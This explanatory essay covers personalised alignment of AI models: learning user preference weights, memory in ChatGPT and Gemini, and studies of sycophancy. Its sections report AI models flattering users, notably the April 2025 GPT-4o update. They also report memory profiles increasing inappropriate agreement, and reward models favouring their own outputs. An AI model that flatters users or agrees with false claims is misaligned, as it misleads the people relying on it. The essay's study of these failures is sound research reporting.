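Suppose a developer learns its base functions from people who all chat in English, and the user in Lyon then writes in French. She may care a lot whether the assistant addresses her with the formal *vous* or the familiar *tu*. None of the training users had to choose between them, so the base functions may not capture the difference. If they don't, the system cannot learn her preference from her choices, however many she makes, because it has no weight to adjust for it.

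*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies a subtler version of this problem for models like PReF. A fixed group of users keeps asking questions and choosing between responses, while the system learns the shared base functions and everyone's weights together. The regret in each round is the difference in value to the user between the response that is truly best for her and the one the system ranks first. Kang proves that if the users are diverse enough, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If they are not, every learner in a broad class has some case in which total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Logarithmic growth is slow, so the system can still learn, but it keeps making occasional errors.

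To define "diverse enough" exactly, let G be the average of λλᵀ over all users, where λ is a user's weight vector, and let g be the difference between the true base functions and a mistaken version of them for some response. Then gᵀGg is the average squared change in the users' rewards when the mistaken version replaces the true one. If it is zero, no user's choices can expose the mistake. Kang requires the average of this quantity over prompts and responses to stay above zero for every mistake that could change which response is best while leaving the users' weights almost the same. This holds whenever the users' weight vectors together span all J directions, but users who weigh everything in the same proportions span only one direction, however many of them there are.

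For example, suppose there are two base functions, brevity and agreement, and every training user values them equally. The users' weight vectors are all multiples of (1, 1), so their choices depend only on the sum of a response's two scores. The system can overstate a response's brevity by one unit and understate its agreement by one unit, so that g = (1, −1) and gᵀGg = 0. Every prediction for the training users stays correct. But a newcomer who likes brevity and doesn't care about agreement will get the wrong response ranked first, and her choices cannot correct the base functions because the developer has already frozen them.

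The theorem covers a finite set of existing users and the base functions they share, so it does not apply to the newcomer in this example or establish how many answers would be enough for one new person. It is also unclear whether Kang's diversity condition can ever fail for the existing users. Kang assumes that the possible models form a closed and bounded class and that each user's best response beats the next best by a fixed margin. If two models in that class give all existing users the same rewards, they also recommend the same responses to them, so failing to learn a direction that their choices never reveal should not harm these users. Kang's result for data collected in advance relies only on these assumptions, not on the diversity condition. The simulations do not settle the question, because the one population that Kang checked for diversity met the condition. The practical risk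 is therefore mainly to newcomers whose tastes differ from those of everyone in the training data.

### Whether shared patterns make ten answers enough

Supporters of these methods can reply that data from other people already provides some information about a new user. If most people belong to a handful of types, 2.8 bits may be nearly enough to identify a new user's type, and the population's data can supply the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues rely on this argument when they say ten answers are enough. It is sound if people's tastes do fall into a few clear patterns and the base functions capture them.

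One way to test the reply is to measure how far general knowledge of people goes without data about the individual. *Personalized RewardBench*, a benchmark by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), has 2,830 questions, each from a different user. For each question, a language model wrote one response to meet criteria derived from the user's stated needs and another to avoid meeting them. Human raters scored both highly on general quality. In the main test, the best reward model picked the response that fitted the user 72–76% of the time across three subject areas, and no model exceeded 76% in any of them. A model that saw the user's criteria was right 98–99% of the time.

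The gap of more than 20 points shows that general good sense misses much of what individuals want. These models had no information about the user, so the result leaves open whether ten answers would close the gap. When Ma, Gao and colleagues gave models a profile based on past activity, accuracy improved in 12 of 15 tests with a larger model but in only five of 15 with a smaller one. The near-perfect score is also a generous upper limit, because Gemini 3 Flash both wrote and judged the responses, and it worked from fixed written criteria, while real users are less consistent.

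*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test, which gave personal and shared models the same data from PRISM and compared them on new users, with about 15 choices per new user. The shared model was right 77.9% of the time, while the seven personal methods ranged from 52.8% to 74.3%. These figures are noisy because they come from a single test choice per user. On all the test choices, the shared model's lead was much smaller. It scored 64.5%, and the personal methods scored 49.1–62.7%, with PReF the closest.

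Rezk and colleagues used a very small language model and altered PReF to score one response at a time, which may have weakened it. On the same dataset, Cai and colleagues found a gain of one point over a shared model, and Lee and colleagues found a gain of 1.4 points. Across these studies, personal reward models seem to make little difference on PRISM, and whether they help or hurt slightly depends on the method and the baseline.

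Personalisation did much better on Reddit summaries, where the differences between users were simple matters of style and each new user supplied 100 choices. The personal methods PAL and LoRe reached 87.0% and 82.6%, compared with 73.7% for the shared model. This fits the sampling formula, since users gave more data and there was less to learn about each of them.

Better predictions of preferences did not reliably lead to better responses. In a third test, Rezk and colleagues had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the researchers' own titles. Methods whose accuracy at predicting preferences differed by 20 points produced titles of almost the same quality. Putting eight of the researcher's earlier examples in the prompt worked better than any personal reward model, at least for language models with 3 billion parameters or more. With the largest model, word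 overlap with the real titles (on a 100-point scale) was 48.9 with the examples, 46.0 with the best reward-guided method and 45.5 without personalisation. The examples might have helped only by showing the model what an academic title looks like, since Rezk and colleagues did not test examples from a different researcher.

The test also shows why some earlier claims of success need caution. When a shared reward model both guided the writing and judged the result, it rated its own output better 99.9% of the time, although the titles were barely closer to the real ones. Independent judges are also hard to build. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models trained to rate personalised responses correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings.

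Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the ten-answer claim in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation from it. They learned the base functions and the shared part from 140 people in Community Alignment, a large dataset of human choices between AI responses, and then fitted only the deviation for 60 new people. With no personal data, the shared part predicted the new people's choices 66.6% of the time. With the personal deviation included, accuracy was 65.4% after five choices from each person, 65.5% after ten, 66.3% after 25 and 66.1% after 50. These losses are small enough to be partly chance, but personal data did not improve accuracy at any of the four sample sizes.

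The team also found a serious error in the code released with LoRe, a method that resembles PReF. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text and each rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart by the brackets alone. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, LoRe's accuracy on new choices fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than a general reward model. Rezk and colleagues had already complained that published code often failed to reproduce the reported results and that many papers lacked a non-personalized baseline.

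To test whether a method that finds no personal tastes is just bad at detecting them, Eldagla and colleagues altered the PRISM data so that one group of users had a strong taste and another had exactly the opposite one. With about 15 choices per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. A dozen or so choices can therefore be enough to reveal a person's taste when people have sharply opposed tastes that the model can represent. Real tastes may be weaker than these artificial ones, or the model's features may represent them badly.

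Sampling error alone does not explain why personal weights showed no benefit in the real data. The typical person in the Community Alignment sample had made 225 choices, about 135 of which were available for fitting. With eight base functions, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.5 for 135 choices, compared with 1.8 for ten. Yet personal weights did not help even when the team looked only at people with more than 250 choices. Inconsistent answers, weak differences between people and missing features could all produce this result, and the experiment cannot separate them. Until another experiment does, a developer with ten ordinary answers from a new user should probably stay close to the shared model for that user, and move away from it only when the answers point strongly and repeatedly in the same direction.

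## What assistants in use remember, and whether users prefer the result

ChatGPT and Gemini save facts and preferences that come up in ordinary chats, and give the model the ones that seem relevant along with a later question. This approach doesn't rely on users to compare responses, so it avoids the shortage of comparisons, but that doesn't mean users prefer the answers.

### What ChatGPT keeps

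OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) explained that users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. ChatGPT saved both kinds of memory as a list of short notes. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past chats and writes its own account of the user. On 4 June 2026 it made an improved version the main memory system, starting with paying users in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the old notes went stale, so ChatGPT could keep suggesting restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. If a note says she is going to Singapore in July, the new process updates it after the trip to say that she went.

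Both systems use memory notes rather than adapters or user vectors, since they supply text as context for the next answer. OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on, according to *Memory in ChatGPT* as it stood in October 2026. This training changes the weights of a model that all users share, so it does not fit the assistant to any one of them.

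By October 2026, memory could draw on much more than chats. OpenAI lists saved notes, user-written instructions, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), some users in the United States could connect bank accounts from May and health records from July, and iCloud mail and calendars followed in October. On a Mac, some paying users can turn on a log of their activity in other apps and on websites, which is off by default. A user who connects her mailbox provides more than a tiny amount of personal data, but little of it shows how she likes her questions answered.

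She can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and some responses list their sources. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for it, and that the list of sources may not show every factor. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT bring a fact up less often. To remove the fact, she has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned it, and any other copy in her files or connected apps. Turning memory off doesn't delete her chats, and ChatGPT can build new memories from them if she turns memory back on. A temporary chat creates no memories, and since August 2026 it has used existing ones only if she chooses that at the start.

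### Gemini, and what differs in Europe

Google's version, Personal Intelligence, draws on past Gemini chats, the user's written instructions and connected apps. It is on by default in each new chat. A user can turn it off for one chat, but Gemini may still use that chat to personalise responses in others.

Much of this is unavailable to the user in Lyon. When Google extended the use of past chats to free users in February 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Europe would get it later. Google says the 2026 beta of Personal Intelligence also excluded the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

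OpenAI offers memory in Europe, but with more conditions than elsewhere. In June 2025 it let ChatGPT use free users' recent conversations in new answers. Free users in the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had to switch this on, while elsewhere it was automatic for everyone who had memory on. Newer features also often arrive later in Europe. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working between conversations, but not for Pro subscribers in those countries. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of the company's announcements, dates their access to 2 December.

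OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026, updated in August) lists two legal grounds for personalising answers, the company's contract with the user and its legitimate interests. Neither requires the user's consent. OpenAI does ask for consent before it uses past chats to choose which ads a user sees.

### What the notes contain

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users, most of them in Europe and a third in the United States. The participants requested copies of their ChatGPT data under the GDPR's right of access and donated them to the researchers. The logs record each time ChatGPT used its memory tool, and they contained 2,050 saved entries from 65 of the 80 users, or about 32 for each of those 65. The data come from the older list of saved notes, before OpenAI replaced it as the main memory system.

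ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. The team searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" or "add to memory", and found them in only 84 cases. This method probably misses some requests, because the listed search terms are English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But the true share of requested entries would have to be many times higher to change the finding that most were unrequested, and the newer system writes memories in the background. Users may still be glad to have entries they didn't request.

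The team then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every entry using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of entries and special category data, such as information about health or religion, in 7%. Just over half of the participants had at least one entry with special category data, and 35% had something about their health. To check the labels, two researchers coded 100 English entries by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% of the time. Such errors especially distort the figure for a rare category. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 4% of the entries without special category data, more than half of the 7% would be false alarms.

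The 28% figure also understates how much of this material the GDPR covers. Every entry belongs to a known account, so even "User likes Nirvana" is legally personal data, although it names no one. The figure is better read as the share of entries that contain identifying details. Of those entries, 41% contained names and 40% contained details of economic, social or cultural identity.

In 2024 OpenAI wrote that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues labelled about 140 of the 2,050 entries (7 per cent) as sensitive, but detected only 84 requests to remember anything. Even if all 84 requests concerned sensitive information, about 60 sensitive entries would have been saved without a request. Mislabelling could account for some of these, but the findings are still reasonable evidence that ChatGPT did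 not always follow the policy.

By the same kind of labelling, 52% of the entries had psychological content, though much of it is less intrusive than that sounds. The largest by far of the team's seven categories of mental state was desires, which appeared in 73% of the psychological entries and includes ordinary preferences and goals. A note that the Lyon user prefers brief answers would count as psychological, and so would one participant's entry about feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family. Human coders agreed with the model much more often here, 93% of the time on average, so the total is fairly reliable, but it includes notes of very different sensitivity.

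The entries mostly reflected what users had written. On average, 84% of an entry's words appeared in the user's earlier messages or memories. This test is loose because common words will match in any long history, and an earlier memory can count as support for a later one. The overlap fell to 47% when the researchers looked only at the message that triggered the entry. In a stricter test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. At that rate, the average user would have about three doubtful entries, though some may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

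A note can also reflect one message accurately but be wrong about the person. The entry about Nirvana came from a request for similar bands, which the user might have made for a friend. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* often found this kind of error when a different model, Llama 3.3, inferred real users' lasting traits from their conversations. Annotators rejected or doubted many more of these traits than of those inferred from conversations that a model had invented. In just over half of the doubtful cases, the model had generalised from too little, for example by inferring that someone was learning French from one translation request. In another 16%, it had mistaken details of the task for facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter.

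Many of these mistakes look fixable. The researchers trained a small model to flag doubtful traits and sent those back for revision. In a trial with 250 traits, annotators accepted 58% before this step and more than 90% after it. But checking cannot add what the user never said, such as a liking for agreement.

### Answers with and without memory

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study in which people repeated 68% of their choices after three days, also tested whether people prefer answers that use their memories. In the study, 87 people used a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile, a list of preferences and 100 recent questions. They edited the results and added events from the past month. For each question, the system retrieved nine of these memories, and one of three models wrote two responses, one with the memories in its prompt and one without. The participant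 then chose the response they would rather receive.

The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories. In the ordinary instructions, they asked it to use them where relevant and appropriate. In the conservative instructions, they allowed it to use them only where they would meaningfully improve the answer, and in the aggressive instructions, they encouraged it to use them wherever possible.

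| Condition | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative instructions | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary instructions | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive instructions | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary instructions | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary instructions | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary instructions | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

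After removing careless or incomplete answers, the team had 821 judgements. If about a third of them fell under each set of instructions, chance could produce a gap of up to about 11 points between memory and no memory, or somewhat more because each person judged several pairs. The gaps under conservative and ordinary instructions are far smaller than that, so the experiment shows no clear preference under either. The gap of nearly 15 points under aggressive instructions is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that people dislike an assistant that brings their personal details into every answer.

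Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred responses that used memory when GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5 wrote them, but clearly preferred responses without it when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The benefit of memory therefore probably depends a lot on how tactfully a model uses it. The per-model figures need some caution. No weighting of them reproduces the overall result for ordinary instructions, so they must cover a somewhat different set of judgements. They also describe models working under the researchers' prompts, and Google's own product may handle memories differently.

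The percentages also do not describe everyday use, because a language model picked, from each person's 100 questions, the 15 pairs in which memory had made the largest well-supported difference. This made good use of the participants' time, but there would presumably be more ties over all 100 questions. The selection does not obviously favour answers with or without memory, since a large change can be an improvement or an intrusion.

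Developers often use automatic judges in place of people, but the judges tested here were poor at predicting which response people preferred. On the 291 pairs about which participants had a strong preference, GPT-5.2, given the memories, was right 58.1% of the time and a standard reward model 52.9%. Always choosing the response without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time. Participants preferred the response with memory in 45% of these pairs, but GPT-5.2 picked it in 67% and the reward model in 81%. An assistant tuned to score well with such a judge would bring up personal details more often than its users want.

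A small model that the team trained on participants' choices predicted new people's choices 72.8% of the time, about as often as participants repeated their own strong preferences three days later. People leaned towards the response with more headings and towards the longer one, and these two features, which are unrelated to memory, had the most weight in the model. Some of the preferences in the table may therefore be about layout. People also liked the personalised response more when the memories were relevant to the question, and less when it assumed things about them that the question did not suggest.

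Models are poor at selecting the memories relevant to a question. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, three annotators each marked about 20% of a user's traits as relevant to a given question, while five language models marked 40–60%. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. After further training on the annotators' judgements, it no longer did, and the share of its selections that the annotators agreed with rose from 27% to 61%.

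Choosing the right traits did not guarantee a better answer. The researchers gave five models only the traits that most annotators had called relevant, and asked each model to write personalised responses. Annotators preferred the personalised response to a generic one in about 45% of cases, and rated it as equal or worse in the other 54.6%. On average, they rated personalised responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly above neutral, while personalisation made answers from two open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, worse.

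The three annotators judged answers meant for strangers, which is a serious weakness because they could not know what the user would have found useful. They also agreed with one another only modestly. The 87 participants in the other experiment judged answers to their own questions, based on their own memories, and they showed no clear preference for personalised answers either. This makes it less likely that the first result was due only to using the wrong judges.

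### What a single answer leaves out

Defenders of memory can reply that these experiments miss its main benefit. OpenAI argues that memory provides shared context, so users don't have to introduce themselves in every conversation. In its example, a user asks what she needs to buy for her underwater photography setup. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general guide to compatible flashes and cables, and she has to work out which ones fit. When it has a memory of which camera and housing she owns, it names the part.

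The reply is strong, because the 87-person experiment left out many questions of this kind. The prompt that collected people's recent questions excluded any that depended on earlier context. The remaining questions made sense on their own, and people had typed in whatever background they thought necessary. A side-by-side test of such questions cannot measure how much typing memory saves, or how much it helps someone pick up a project after a week away. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* acknowledges that it covers only single responses and that longer conversations may call for a different use of memory.

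But the reply supports using memory only for facts that a question depends on, such as the user's camera or vegetarian diet. It gives no reason to add personal details to an answer that was complete without them, which is what participants disliked under aggressive instructions. An assistant could still save users most of the effort and avoid much of the annoyance by using a memory only when the answer would otherwise be wrong or the user would have to repeat herself.

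Data from people using these products over months would be better evidence, and the companies are best placed to supply it. OpenAI's published test results are narrower. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the company's internal scores for 2025 and 2026. Recall of relevant facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, following the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy on questions whose answers change with time from 52.2% to 75.1%.

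These are large improvements in memory, although ChatGPT still failed to follow a known preference in more than a quarter of the tests. They do not show that users prefer the result. According to OpenAI, each prompt in the factual recall test requires a fact about the user, and the model scores well if it uses that fact correctly. An assistant that overuses memory can do well on a test unless the test also includes prompts where the assistant should not use memory.

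Behavioural data from OpenAI, reported in September 2026, showed that more than 70% of people using ChatGPT's health feature let it draw on their connected health data without asking each time. These users evidently find repeated permission requests a nuisance, which supports the argument about saved effort. But they had already chosen to connect their medical records or fitness data, so they are probably more comfortable with personalisation than most people. The figure also measures only permission, and people can permit a use of their data without finding the answers any better. OpenAI cited the figure as its reason for changing the default so that new users of the feature start with fewer permission requests. Later figures will be harder to interpret because many people never change a default.

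A company could get a clearer answer by turning memory off at random for some of the users who agree to take part, then comparing how often the two groups repeat background information, finish their tasks and come back. Users with memory off would have to explain their camera again, so this test would measure effort that side-by-side comparisons miss. Google also has direct comparisons, because Gemini lets users regenerate a personalised response without personalisation and see both versions. These users are a skewed sample, since people have little reason to regenerate an answer they like, but their choices could at least show which kinds of personal detail users most want to remove.

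## When fitting a user's preferences becomes flattery

Most of the experiments described so far judged personalisation by which answer the user preferred. A flattering answer can pass that test even when it leaves her worse informed, and researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Agreement is not a fault when the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. This means endorsing a claim, a preference or a user's opinion of herself when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

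To apply this definition, the team first labels the user's claim as valid, partly valid, false, unsupported, contested among experts, a matter of faith or values, or impossible to check because it concerns the user's own experience. They then place the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. Failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting counts as sycophancy, even if the response never states agreement. In one of their examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the assistant replies that the picture is "complex and still debated", which treats a refuted claim as an open question without endorsing it.

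### Short answers, a moral conviction and a false belief

If the user in Lyon likes short answers, the assistant can give them, because a taste is not a claim that might need correcting. The same goes for warmth, formality and technical level. Brevity becomes a problem only when it removes something she needs. If she asks whether to resign before finding another job, a short answer would fail her if it didn't mention that people who resign in France usually cannot claim unemployment benefit. On the Meta scale, this kind of omission ranks just below implicit agreement.

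Suppose a user believes that antibiotics will cure her flu. The assistant should tell her that flu is caused by a virus and that antibiotics do not work against viruses, even if her profile affects how it says this. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cardiologist. If she asks about a new treatment guideline, the assistant can use technical terms and skip the introduction. If she favours treatment A for a patient whose test results support treatment B, her profession is no reason to recommend A.

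Moral convictions are harder to handle. If a user thinks it wrong to eat animals, the assistant should plan her meals accordingly, without arguing with her or praising her for it. The Meta guidelines treat claims rooted in faith or values this way. But if she adds that a vegan diet supplies enough vitamin B12 without supplements or fortified food, the assistant should correct her, because that factual claim is false. The assistant should also challenge some moral judgements. In another Meta example, a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould plans to attack the landlord's ratings from several accounts. A sycophantic response goes along with the plan, while a good one accepts that the anger is justified and suggests one honest, detailed review instead.

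A rough test for flattery is to keep the user's circumstances fixed and change only her opinions. If the assistant's answer to a factual question changes, it is probably telling her what she wants to hear. The test does not work for questions of value, where good advice should depend on what she cares about.

### How ten choices could produce a flatterer

A system that closely fits a user's choices may learn to flatter her, whether or not she wanted flattery, if three premises are all true: people sometimes choose agreement over accuracy, a few choices are not enough to distinguish this preference from others, and tuning an assistant strengthens whatever preferences the system has inferred.

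In the running example, the user's ten choices determine only the sum of her weights on brevity and agreement, so a user vector of (1.39, 0) explains them as well as (0, 1.39).

These vectors lead to different assistants. Suppose she says that antibiotics will cure her flu. Before tuning, the model would agree 10% of the time and otherwise correct her at equal length, and the agreeing response scores one unit higher on agreement. In the idealised case Halpern and colleagues describe, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βw), where w is her weight on agreement and β is the strength of the tuning. If w is 0, the chance of agreement stays at 10%. If w is 1.39 and β is 1, it rises to 31%. PReF's even split gives her a weight of 0.54 on agreement, which raises the chance to 16% when β is 1 and to 96% when β is 10. A user who cares only about brevity could therefore get an assistant that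 nearly always confirms her mistake. A real system would also reward accuracy, so these figures illustrate the mechanism, not its likely size. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same mechanism in pooled training and identifies a bias in raters' choices that predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness.

PReF would next ask her to choose between a short response with objections and a long one that agrees with her, which would help distinguish these vectors. She will pick the short one 80% of the time if she cares only about brevity, and 20% of the time if she cares only about agreement. If the odds between the two vectors start even, one answer makes them four to one, and three matching answers make them 64 to one.

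If a user picks a response that agrees with her over one that corrects her, the system would not know from that choice whether she prefers agreement to accuracy. Someone who believes that antibiotics cure flu will think the agreeing response is accurate, and may pick it because she wants the truth. To find out, the system could show her both responses again after she has read a reliable source, or ask her whether she wants to know when she is wrong. She may say yes and still pick the agreeing response next time, but her answer would give the developer a reason not to reward that choice.

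Suppose she does like agreement for its own sake. A defender of personal alignment could say that adults may choose to be flattered, and that a developer who overrides her choice is imposing its own taste. This argument is good for tone and encouragement but much weaker for her question about the flu, because she presumably asked in order to get better, and agreeing with her defeats that purpose.

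### Whether people choose agreement over accuracy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the first premise on three datasets of human choices between responses. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website voted for their preferred response. Community Alignment contains choices made by people in five countries. They graded 41,783 examples in which the user made at least one claim. Each gap below is the percentage of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable response minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

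| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People's overall preference for agreement is modest. The two responses were equally agreeable in 40–70% of pairs, depending on the dataset. In the rest, people chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Part of this preference is harmless, since agreeing with a valid factual claim is usually correct.

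The Meta team concludes that the data do not support the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the gap was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. People sometimes choose agreement when they should not, but how often depends on who is choosing and what the researchers ask them to judge. Across the three datasets combined, the preference for agreement was also stronger when users signalled that they wanted validation. The same may be true of the user in Lyon, who hinted at her own view in every question.

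An average gap of nine points could come from a mild preference shared by most people or a strong preference held by a few. In the second case, a personal model would fit those few people most closely and flatter them most.

Another of the team's experiments supports the claim that tuning strengthens a bias. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, the team had a language model write one set of scoring instructions that rewarded the value and another that rewarded its opposite. Some instructions confused the value with agreement. The set for social harmony, for example, rewarded responses that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small model on each set. After ten training steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than models trained to show the opposites. After 1,000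 steps, the difference was 2.95 points. The team had picked these values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 random values gave differences in both directions, so the experiment shows that tuning can amplify the bias but not how commonly it does.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours.

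The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had each looked useful alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. In a shorter statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

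Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users' reactions were positive. It later called this the wrong decision. Any study that measures personalisation only by how often people prefer the adapted answer has the same weakness, because a high score could reflect either good adaptation or flattery. This includes the small human trials of PReF and FSPO.

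The GPT-4o episode suggests that feedback from users can outweigh a developer's other goals without anyone intending it. It does not show that fitting an assistant to an individual leads to flattery, because GPT-4o was one model for everyone. But a user vector fitted to one person's ratings would carry the same risk unless the developer combined it with a shared reward for accuracy that those ratings could not outweigh.

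OpenAI also wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Several research groups have since looked for one.

### What a profile does to the answer

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a test set of 3,298 messages from 953 invented users. Each message makes a claim and invites the assistant to agree. Fourteen models answered the messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user placed directly before each one. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

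Extra text alone does not explain the increase. A different person's profile had little effect on the rate, and a long series of maths, science and coding questions lowered it by 1.45 points. When that series came between the user's profile and the message, the rate was only 2.42 points higher than with no context.

Here a description of who the users were was enough to produce flattery, whereas the argument about ten choices relied on an inference that the user liked agreement. If the assistant in Lyon stores the note "prefers brief answers", the note may carry little risk, but a note that its user supports rent caps could change what the assistant tells her about their effects.

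The team warns that its figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use, because invented users express their views more clearly than real people do and the researchers wrote each message to fit its user's profile. How a user asked made a larger difference than the profile. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of the messages that signalled a wish for validation, compared with 14% of those that invited criticism.

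To collect real conversations, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at American universities use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The team then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

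| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with a memory profile | Change with full conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

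Jain and colleagues report these changes as percentages, but the outcome is yes or no, so they are percentage points. With a profile, Gemini's sycophancy rate rose from 30% to roughly 75%. For Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The researchers also told the models to personalise when they supplied the profile, which may explain part of this larger effect. Conversations that had nothing to do with the user also raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models, so some of the effect of context does not come from information about the user.

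The study has only ten scenarios and 38 students, and the researchers built the profiles themselves because they could not test the memory features of commercial products. GPT 5.1's results show that the increase is not inevitable. But GPT 5.1 began at 41%, so a model can be too agreeable even when a profile does not make it more so.

The students also rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Giving the model access to their conversations made no significant difference on average. But when the model had inferred a student's views accurately, the explanations were rated about a quarter to half a point closer to those views on a four-point scale. Jain and colleagues call this perspective sycophancy. That label is open to dispute, because an explanation of a tax policy can start from what a reader cares about and still be accurate, and the ratings do not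 show whether the explanations left out facts or opposing arguments.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by giving them a list of memories and a question. The median failure rate was 53% in tests of whether irrelevant memories leaked into the answer, and about 97% in tests of sycophancy. The team used an automated search to find memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any of three answers failed, so these rates do not describe everyday use. If the three answers were independent, a failure rate of about 70% per answer would produce the 97% median. GPT-5.2 did best on sycophancy and still failed 59% of the cases. A model that uses helpful memories well can still be sycophantic. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of the cases that tested use of helpful memories, but failed every sycophancy case.

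Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested six models on 1,700 items and found that overall scores fell by 26–61% once the models had a memory system. Three quarters of the items test for irrelevant personal details or repetitive answers rather than sycophancy, but the sycophancy scores also fell sharply. On a scale where 100 means full resistance to sycophancy, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 on false factual claims without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. On moral and social dilemmas, it fell from 83 to between 43 and 51. After adjusting for length, models gave more than twice as much attention to the memories as to the question. Attention here measures how strongly each part of the prompt affects the model's internal calculations, so this is a plausible but unproven explanation of the drop.

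### Remedies that researchers have tested

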